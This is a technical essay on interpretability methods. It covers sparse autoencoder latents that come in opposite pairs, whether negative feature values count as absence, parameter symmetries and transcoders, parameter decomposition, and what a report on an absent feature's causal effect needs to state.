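SAEs with non-negative latents often contain pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that these pairs reflect something real about the network, rather than a failure of optimisation, as Gao and colleagues had guessed. They studied *dense* latents, which are on for more than 10% of tokens. Most of the latents that were on for more than 30% of tokens had a partner that read the activation vector with nearly opposite weights and wrote in nearly the opposite direction. The natural explanation is that the SAE uses two latents to describe positions along one line.

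Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from the SAE's training. They removed the directions of all the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations at one layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, dense latents still appeared. Longer training didn't reduce their number either. This is strong evidence that dense latents aren't just a training failure, though it concerns the lines themselves more than why the SAE gives each line two latents.

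Some of these lines have a recognisable function. One pair's combined activation closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing the direction of one latent in the pair lowers that uncertainty. Neither high nor low uncertainty is obviously an absence.

Another pair is harder to describe. In one text, its first latent was on for facts about casinos and its second for a search for a buyer. In another text, the two latents were on for healthcare and for a press conference. Steering towards one of the latents made the model write about the topic that had activated that latent earlier in the same text. A language model used to judge the results found the topic unclear in 4% of cases when comparing them with examples from that text, but in 71% when the examples came from other texts. The line may therefore represent which of two current topics the text is on, in which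 case no fixed concept is absent when one of the latents is off. Sun and colleagues note that they can explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and that some may mix several sparse features.

According to Dorrell, Sun and colleagues also found that these pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can be negative. So the network itself seems to contain the line, and the rule against negative values splits it into two latents. Dorrell offers a theory of when this split happens in an idealised SAE that describes a single variable and has a very small penalty on activity. If the variable is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, the best SAE has one latent for it. Otherwise, it generally has two, pointing in opposite directions.

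This is because the SAE's zero point is learned. For the SAE to reconstruct every value exactly, the latents' total activity on an input has to equal the distance between the variable's value and the zero point. Training minimizes the average activity, so it puts the zero point at the median, which has the smallest average distance to the values. If more than half of the values are at the minimum, the median is there too, and one latent can cover everything above it. If the median is between the minimum and maximum, the SAE needs one latent for each side.

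Let us apply this to k, the amount of "familiar name", with three different mixtures of names in the SAE's training data.

| Names with k = 0 | Names with k = 0.5 | Names with k = 1 | Zero point | A latent is on for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 40% | 0 | k = 1 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | k = 0 and k = 1, one latent each |
| 40% | none | 60% | 1 | k = 0 |

In the second case, the average activity is 0.35, compared with 0.45 if the SAE used 0 as its zero point, and every latent is now off only for moderately familiar names. Dorrell notes that one latent is also enough when more than half of the values lie at the other extreme, as in the third case. There, unfamiliar names turn the latent on and familiar names leave it off. D would still be max(0, 1 − 2k) in all three cases, so which names count as having nothing present depends on the SAE's training data, not on how the network uses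 k.

If the theory is right, a pair of opposite latents can be the best solution available, rather than a sign that the SAE failed to find a better one. The theory also fits the observation that dense latents are never on for more than half of the tokens. But it assumes that only one variable is involved and that the SAE always finds the best description, which real encoders may not do.

A pair of opposite latents also doesn't show that the network has a single two-ended concept. If the pressure is normal on 90% of inputs, too low on 5% and too high on 5%, the median is "normal" and the SAE needs two latents, each active on 5% of inputs. Two unrelated features that lie in opposite directions on one line, each present on about 5% of inputs, would produce almost the same pattern. The single-variable explanation is more convincing for dense pairs. If two independent features were each present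 on 40% of inputs, they would occur together and cancel out on 16% of inputs, which is a lot of interference in exchange for saving one dimension.

### Off for one feature and on for another

Bal shows what can go wrong when a researcher overlooks the sign of a match. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained an SAE on the compressed activations, with 128 latents and 4 active at a time. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the closest direction. As is common, the measure ignored sign, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a feature counted as a perfect match. By this measure, all 22 features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

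Latent 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, because the network had stored these features in almost exactly opposite directions. When only feature 1 was present, the latent was always on. When only feature 8 was present, it was off on all 500 inputs, so it could not be used to detect feature 8, and setting it to zero could have no effect. But when Bal set it to a negative value, feature 8 appeared in the network's output, and this effect was 310 times the average effect on other features.

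The zero at latent 78 is a false absence if we take it to mean that feature 8 is absent. Unlike absorption, this error doesn't require one feature to imply another, and a better SAE doesn't remove it, because the latent can match more accurately and still point in the wrong direction. The steering shows that the network responds to the direction, but it is little evidence of what the latent does in normal operation, because it used a negative value, which this SAE can never produce by itself.

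Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for the whole line. However, the search kept only the closest match of either sign, so it could have missed a second latent that points towards feature 8 slightly less accurately. The SAE had room for one, with 128 latents for 22 features, and opposite pairs are common in other SAEs. If there was such a latent, feature 8 would have been visible in it, though not in the latent the search kept.

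The study is also small, with a single author, one toy network and one random seed. Its five cases of this kind come from two SAEs and involve only three pairs of features. Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by example sentences. Only seven concepts had a reasonably close matching latent, and one of those latents never activated for its concept. This sample is too small to estimate how often this happens in real models.

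### Three values of k

So far, k has never been negative in the small network. Suppose it is −1 for names the network treats as invented, 0 for ordinary unfamiliar names and 1 for familiar ones. To test whether −1 counts as an absence, we can compare the downstream effects of each value. The table does this for three possible readers of k. The first is D as we defined it. In the second, a ReLU unit computes r = max(0, k), and D reads r instead of k. The third is a new unit, F = max(0, −k).

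| k | D reads k directly | D reads r | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When D reads k directly, an invented name (k = −1) pushes three times as hard towards declining as an ordinary unfamiliar one (k = 0), as we would expect if −1 were the opposite of familiarity. When D reads r, both values have the same effect, so a negative k counts as an absence just as zero does. F responds only to negative values, so for F "invented name" is a feature in its own right, and ordinary unfamiliar names have the same effect as familiar ones.

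All three readers could exist in one network. Each component that reads the residual stream applies its own weights, and many then apply a nonlinear function that removes differences within part of its input range. The activation vector alone therefore doesn't determine which components will respond to the difference between −1 and 0. The question of whether a negative k is an absence has a single answer only if every component that reads k treats negative values the same way.

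The same unit can distinguish a negative projection from a zero one on some inputs but not on others. Suppose a ReLU unit receives the projection k and an unrelated feature m, and outputs max(0, k + m). When m is 0, k values of −1, 0 and 1 give outputs of 0, 0 and 1, so a negative projection has the same effect as an absent feature. When m is 1, the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, so all three cases differ. This is probably common, because neurons in real networks receive input from many features at once.

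The result also depends on how far downstream we look. If the network declines whenever D is above zero, it declines at both k = −1 and k = 0, so its replies don't show that D differs. But suppose that on another prompt, a different part of the network pushes towards answering with a strength of 2, and the stronger push wins. Then the network declines when D is 3 and answers when D is 1, so the difference in D determines the reply.

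Replacing k with −k doesn't affect this test. The flat part of the ReLU's response moves to the other side of zero, but the unit still gives the same output for the same two kinds of name. So on the view that absence lies in the description, the minus sign depends on how we label the direction, but whether two states have the same effect does not.

The test also shows a weakness in defining absence by inhibition. If we make an invented name sound more familiar, so that k rises from −1 to 0, F falls from 1 to 0. By Hesse and colleagues' definition, F then encodes the absence of familiarity, though it is simpler to say that F detects invented names. The definition can't distinguish a unit that responds to a feature's absence from one that responds to the feature's opposite, or to an unrelated feature on the same line.

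To run the test on a real network, researchers would need a negative value that the feature takes on real inputs. They would set the feature to that value, to zero and to an equally large positive value, leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged, and record the response of each component that reads the feature. Many transformers use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so the responses to the negative value and zero would rarely be identical. A better test would be whether the step from negative to zero changes the response much less than the step from zero to positive. The experiments with signed latents as two-way dials partly do this, but they measure the combined result of all the components that read the feature, so they don't show which ones respond differently to negative values and zero.

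An SAE that turns negative values into zeros would lose little that the network uses if hardly any readers responded differently to zero and negative values. If many did, those zeros would be a poor basis for explanations. In the small network, a non-negative latent for "familiar name" is off both when k is 0 and when k is −1. A researcher who takes "off" to mean k = 0 will predict that D is 1, but for an invented name, where k is −1, D is 3.

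## What stays the same when the description changes

The difference between k = −1 and k = 0 can affect what the network does, but the minus sign is only a label. To separate facts about a system from effects of how we describe it, physicists look for *invariants*, quantities that stay the same under every description. Suppose one surveyor measures heights from sea level and another from the town square. They disagree about the height of a church door, and perhaps about whether it is negative, but they agree on how far the tower rises above the door. We can likewise ask which facts about an absent feature stay the same when we rewrite the network without changing what it computes.

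### Changes that leave the computation alone

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the known ones in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is reordering, where we swap two units in a layer along with all their connections and nothing else changes.

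A ReLU unit can also be rescaled by any positive factor without changing the network's output. For example, if we double D's incoming weight and its constant, D becomes max(0, 2 − 4k), and halving D's outgoing weights cancels the change. The size of a ReLU unit's activation is therefore partly a matter of convention, but rescaling never changes whether the unit is on.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for tanh, because doubling the input of tanh doesn't double its output. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so we can reverse the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh unit. This changes a value of −0.8 to 0.8 and leaves a value of 0 unchanged.

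Llama and many other current language models use *gated units*. Such a unit computes two numbers from its input, passes one (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other (the linear half). If we reverse the signs of both the linear half and the unit's outgoing weights, the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. For example, if the gate gives 2 and the linear half is −3, the unit's activation changes from −6 to 6, and the reversed weights cancel the change. So we can't interpret the sign of a unit's activation in Llama without also knowing the signs of its outgoing weights.

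Linear steps allow much more freedom to change the description. An attention head uses only the products of its queries and keys, so Zhao and colleagues can apply any invertible change to the queries and undo it in the keys, though in Llama the method of encoding positions limits which changes they can use. At the network's output, adding the same number to the score of every possible next word leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the network gives a word no support.

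The residual stream matters most here because researchers usually look for features there. We have already rotated its coordinates. In a network without normalisation, we can also stretch or skew them if we adjust every component that reads from the stream or writes to it to match. We can also move the origin by adding a fixed vector to the stream and correcting the constants of the components that read it.

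Normalisation limits which of these changes we can make. Llama uses RMS normalisation, which divides the stream by its length. If we stretch one direction or move the origin, the length changes by a factor that varies from input to input, and no fixed adjustment of the weights can correct for this. We can still rotate or reflect the stream, or multiply all of it by one positive number. Layer normalisation, an older method, first subtracts the average of the entries, so with it we can also add the same number to every entry.

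Normalisation therefore measures length from the origin, which gives the origin a role in the network. This doesn't establish that features are absent at the origin, or determine which directions to measure them along.

There may be further symmetries. For two-layer ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues report a proof that reordering and positive rescaling are the only ones, unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary. For deeper networks in which every layer is wider than the input, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that a non-negligible share of weight settings have no others. Settings in which a unit is never on do have others. The unit's pre-activation could be −1 or −7 on every input without changing the network's output, so its distance below zero has no meaning.

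### Zeros and differences

The table applies some of these changes to the small network, which we assume has no normalisation. It describes familiarity with three different coordinates and rewrites D's pre-activation to match.

| Coordinate | Value for Batkin | Value for Jordan | D's pre-activation | Result for Batkin | Result for Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 1 | 1 − 2k | 1 | −1 |
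| p = k + 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 − 2p | 1 | −1 |
| q = 5 − 2k | 5 | 3 | q − 4 | 1 | −1 |

Batkin's familiarity is zero only in the first row, and in the third row familiarity goes down when we move from Batkin to Jordan. The coordinate's zero and sign therefore change with the description, but D's pre-activation doesn't, because D is a real unit and the network computes the same number however we label the stream. Rescaling D would double or halve both results, but would not change their signs. If the network also contained a unit that computes max(0, k), as in the test with three values of k, the zero of k would stay the same too, as the point where that unit switches on.

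The effect of a *displacement* also stays the same. A displacement is a vector that we add to the activation vector at a given place in the network. The change from Batkin to Jordan is +1 in k, +1 in p and −2 in q, but it always takes D's pre-activation from 1 to −1. Moving the origin doesn't alter a displacement, just as a rise of ten degrees is the same in Celsius and in kelvin.

The definition of inhibition in *What is Missing?* requires that adding a concept lower the neuron's activation. For a ReLU neuron, no permitted rescaling can turn that fall into a rise. But if we reverse the signs of a tanh neuron's input weights, bias and output weights, adding the concept raises the activation instead, so a neuron that encoded an absence now encodes a presence. The same can happen with a gated neuron. The effect on the network's output is the same in both versions, so for such neurons it is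 safer to define inhibition by its downstream effects.

### Why "turn k on" is not yet a displacement

Suppose a researcher reports that turning k on would have lowered the activation of some unit. To check this, we need to know what happens to everything else. Take a new unit

E = max(0, 1 − 0.5k − 0.5m)

and start from k = m = 0, where E is 1. If we raise k to 1 and hold m fixed, E falls to 0.5. A colleague prefers to describe the stream by k and the sum s = k + m, so for her E = max(0, 1 − 0.5s). She also raises k to 1, but holds s fixed, and E stays at 1.

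Both researchers measure k in the same way, from the same zero, and raise it by the same amount. But the second researcher keeps s at 0, which requires m to fall to −1 as k rises. So although "turn k on" describes both changes, in terms of k and m the first researcher adds the vector (1, 0) and the second adds (1, −1).

The negative value of m isn't essential. Let k stand for "famous athlete" and m for "famous musician", and start with a musician, so that k = 0, m = 1 and E = 0.5. Raising k while holding m fixed gives someone famous as both, and E falls to 0. Raising k while holding s fixed replaces the musician with an athlete, and E stays at 0.5. Someone who says "if this had been a famous athlete" could mean either change. The interventionist's criteria for good variables don't rule out either description, because in both we can set each variable without setting the other.

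The same choice is easy to miss with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers measure a latent with the encoder but usually switch it on by adding its decoder direction. Two SAEs could therefore give a latent the same value on every input, yet switching it on could have a different effect in each. Absorption makes this a practical concern, since adding the direction of Gemma's "short" latent also adds some of "starts with S".

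We could avoid dictionaries by subtracting the activation vector for the Batkin question from the one for the Jordan question. This gives a fully specified displacement between two states the network reaches. It also includes everything else that differs between the two prompts, such as the fact that Jordan played basketball. If adding it makes the network answer, we learn that some difference between the prompts matters, but not that familiarity does.

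### Rewriting a unit that is on as one that is off

At least for ReLU units, whether a unit is on seems safe from redescription. It is less safe when a linear path runs beside the unit, because

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

The right-hand side is z + 0 when z is positive and z + (−z) = 0 when z is negative. This is an example of two units that switch at the same boundary, the exception in the proof about two-layer networks. The identity also holds exactly for GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many transformers use instead of ReLU, because all three functions have the form z × g(z), where g(z) + g(−z) = 1. For ReLU, this sum is 1 everywhere except at z = 0, where z × g(z) is 0 anyway.

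For D, z is 1 − 2k. Let M = max(0, 2k − 1) be the mirrored unit.

| k | D | Linear path, 1 − 2k | M | Linear path + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original version, the network declines to answer about Batkin because D is on. In the rewritten version, the only unit, M, is off, and the linear path supplies the whole push towards declining. For Jordan, D is off in the original version, while in the rewritten version M is on and cancels the −1 from the linear path. D encodes the absence of familiarity by the inhibition definition, and M encodes its presence. Both versions change their response to k at 0.5, and their total output is the same for every k.

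To make this exchange, we need a linear path that can carry z. *Skip transcoders* have one. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, give the formula

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

in which the first term comes from the sparse units and W_skip x is the linear path. On one small model, Pythia-160M, substituting an ordinary transcoder with 32 active units for part of the model raised its prediction loss by 1.23%, but adding the linear path reduced this to 0.73%. The units were about as easy to interpret as before. Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis of the linear path for later work. An explanation that lists only the active units will therefore miss whatever the path contributes.

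If a skip transcoder used ReLUs, we could reverse the sign of any unit's pre-activation and absorb the difference into W_skip and b₂ without changing the output. With TopK, this isn't exact, because reversing the sign also changes the pre-activation's rank. The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku has no free linear path in its equations, so this ambiguity doesn't affect its "can't answer" features.

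The residual stream is also a linear path around each MLP block, though a fixed one. Without normalisation, it is enough to mirror one of the network's own units. Suppose the stream is a single number x, and a block turns it into y = x + max(0, x). By the identity, y is also 2x + max(0, −x). If we measure the stream after this block in units twice as large, its value becomes

y/2 = x + 0.5 × max(0, −x)

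and later components can double their reading weights to compensate. When x is 1, the original unit is on and the mirrored one is off, and later components receive 2 in both cases. So in such a network even a real unit's pre-activation survives only up to its sign. Normalisation prevents this in ordinary transformers. A unit there reads the stream after division by its length, so z isn't a linear function of the stream and the fixed path can't carry it.

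When the exchange is available, the two versions have identical outputs, so the reconstruction error can't favour either. But with a sparsity penalty on the number of active units, training should favour the version that is off more often. If k is 1 on 10% of the training inputs and 0 on the rest, M is on for 10% of them and D for 90%, so training should favour M. If k were 1 on 70% of the inputs, D would be on for only 30%, and training should favour D.

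Some methods penalise total activity instead. D's average activity exceeds M's by the average of z, so this penalty favours M when z's average is positive and D when it is negative. The two penalties usually favour the same version, but not always. If a unit's z is 0.1 on 90% of inputs and −5 on the rest, D's average activity is 0.09 and M's is 0.5, so the penalty on total activity favours D even though D is on nine times as often.

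If a unit in such a transcoder is off, this may mean only that the input lies on the more common side of a boundary. The function that the transcoder computes determines the boundary, but which side counts as "off" depends on how often the training inputs fall on each side.

### Inactive because removable

Instead of looking for absence in the activation vector, we could also ask which weights a network needs on a given input. *Parameter decomposition* tries to split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights. The network should use as few parts as possible on any input, and each part should be as simple as possible. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed an early version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposed a later one with the same aims.

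Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple parts, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies its input by a reading vector v and writes the result along a vector u. A part is *causally unimportant* on an input if we can fully or partly remove it, along with any selection of other unimportant parts, without changing the network's output.

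In the small network, the weight of −2 on k is one such part. It is unimportant when k is 0, because removing it leaves D at 1, but important when k is 1, because removing it raises D from 0 to 1.

The phrase "any selection" matters when parts cancel, as the weights on the rotated coordinates u and v do when k is 0 and m is 1. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes D to 2 or 0. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count both as important. Their method favours descriptions with few important parts, so it would select the one with a single weight on k, because that weight is unimportant here. This is a better reason to prefer k than the sparsity of the coordinates, because it reflects how D depends on the stream.

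Nobody can test every selection of parts in a real model. Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict how important each part is on each input. They check its predictions by removing parts it predicts are unimportant, choosing some selections at random and searching for others that do the most damage. The decomposition contains about 10,000 parts that are important on at least one input, and the model uses an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

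The number of parts in use hardly depended on how many were available. When the researchers varied the capacity from half to four times that of their main decomposition, they found between 6,500 and 7,000 parts in use each time, by a slightly different count. In ordinary transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. So a list of inactive parts depends less on this one setting than a list of inactive latents does.

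Removing the "unimportant" parts leaves the output only approximately unchanged. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with non-zero importance, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. They also searched for harmful removals and measured how far the output probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" parts can change the output a great deal. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such removals isn't desirable, because a long enough search can exploit slight interference in parts that play almost no role. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

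The parts also vary between training runs. The average cosine similarity with the best match in another run was 0.52 for reading vectors and 0.48 for writing vectors. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.61 or 0.81, depending on their design. But transcoders trained to match the model's final output, as the parts are, scored slightly lower than the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" rather than a single correct decomposition.

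Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose two units both push towards declining and either is enough. We can remove either one without changing the reply, but not both. A method that minimises the number of important parts will count one as important and the other as unimportant, although both are working. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test for this. If a part has a hidden equivalent among the inactive ones, removing it should do more damage when only the active parts remain than it does in the full model. The test showed that a decomposition of a toy model built with redundancy had missed many parts. It also gave preliminary evidence of a few omissions in a decomposition for CSS code, but none in one for code that uses the Python libraries numpy and pandas.

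Bushnaq and colleagues correctly point out that because they remove weights, they don't need to choose a baseline for the activations, such as zero or the mean. But there is still a baseline, because removing a weight has the same effect on a unit as setting the number the unit reads through that weight to zero, measured from the stream's origin. In a network without normalisation, we could move the origin and describe D as max(0, 7 − 2p). Removing the weight on p would then change D from 1 to 7 for Batkin, so a previously unimportant weight would become important. Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses RMS normalisation, which rules out moving the origin, so the network's design fixes the baseline.

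Removing a weight can also show us what the network is using, but to find out whether the absence of k made a difference, we need to raise k. When k is 0, we can remove the weight on k, so by this definition the weight isn't involved in declining. But raising k would still make the network answer. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from a similar assumption to the removal test, that we can change the uninvolved directions in a network's weights without affecting its output. With k at 0, we could change the weight on k from −2 to −5, or to +3, and D would stay at 1. But with a weight of +3, raising k would no longer make the network answer. So networks that work identically on this input, in every unit and output, can differ in whether the absence of k made a difference.

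Removing an active feature can still help us find inactive ones that matter. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features "one ablation away" from being active. For Jordan, D is such a feature, because removing k turns it on.

### What a report needs to state

Anyone who claims that an absent feature caused an output should first state the displacement, including which vector they added, at which layer and position, how large it was, and what they held fixed. A label doesn't specify these details, as the "turn k on" example showed. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and tried a range of layers, then used the layer where the effect was largest. This is a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but readers need to know about it because the largest of many effects tends to overstate the typical one.

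The report should also give the reference state (the input and the activation vector before the change) and the state that counts as absence. Raising k by 0.5 switches D off if k starts at 0 but has no effect on D if k starts at 0.5. The state that counts as absence can be obvious in one setting and not in another. *What is Missing?* describes earlier work on images of handwritten digits that equated absence with black pixels, but points out that in a photograph a black pixel may itself mean something.

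The next thing to specify is the downstream reader, the unit or output whose change counts as the effect. The same displacement can affect different readers differently. Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of an "active" part for this reason. A part may respond strongly to the activation vector and still be unimportant for the final output, because later parts suppress its effect. If the evidence comes from a transcoder, the researcher should repeat the test in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later but much worse after many layers.

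Finally, the report should list all the dictionaries that the researcher tried, with their sizes, sparsity settings and random seeds, including those in which the feature was on or had no matching latent. A fully specified displacement has the same effect whichever dictionary we use to describe it, but we may name it differently. For example, a vector that one dictionary describes as adding "familiar name" might be a mixture of several latents in another.

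The inhibition definition in *What is Missing?* covers much of this, since it specifies a change to the input, an input context and a particular neuron. For the small network, a complete report could be short. On the question about Batkin, with k = 0 and m = 0, adding the vector (1, 0) to the stream lowered D from 1 to 0 and the network answered. In a dictionary with the rotated coordinates u and v, the same vector is an increase of 0.71 in each. A researcher who doubts that k = 0 is an absence could still repeat the experiment, and if D stayed at 1, the report would be false.
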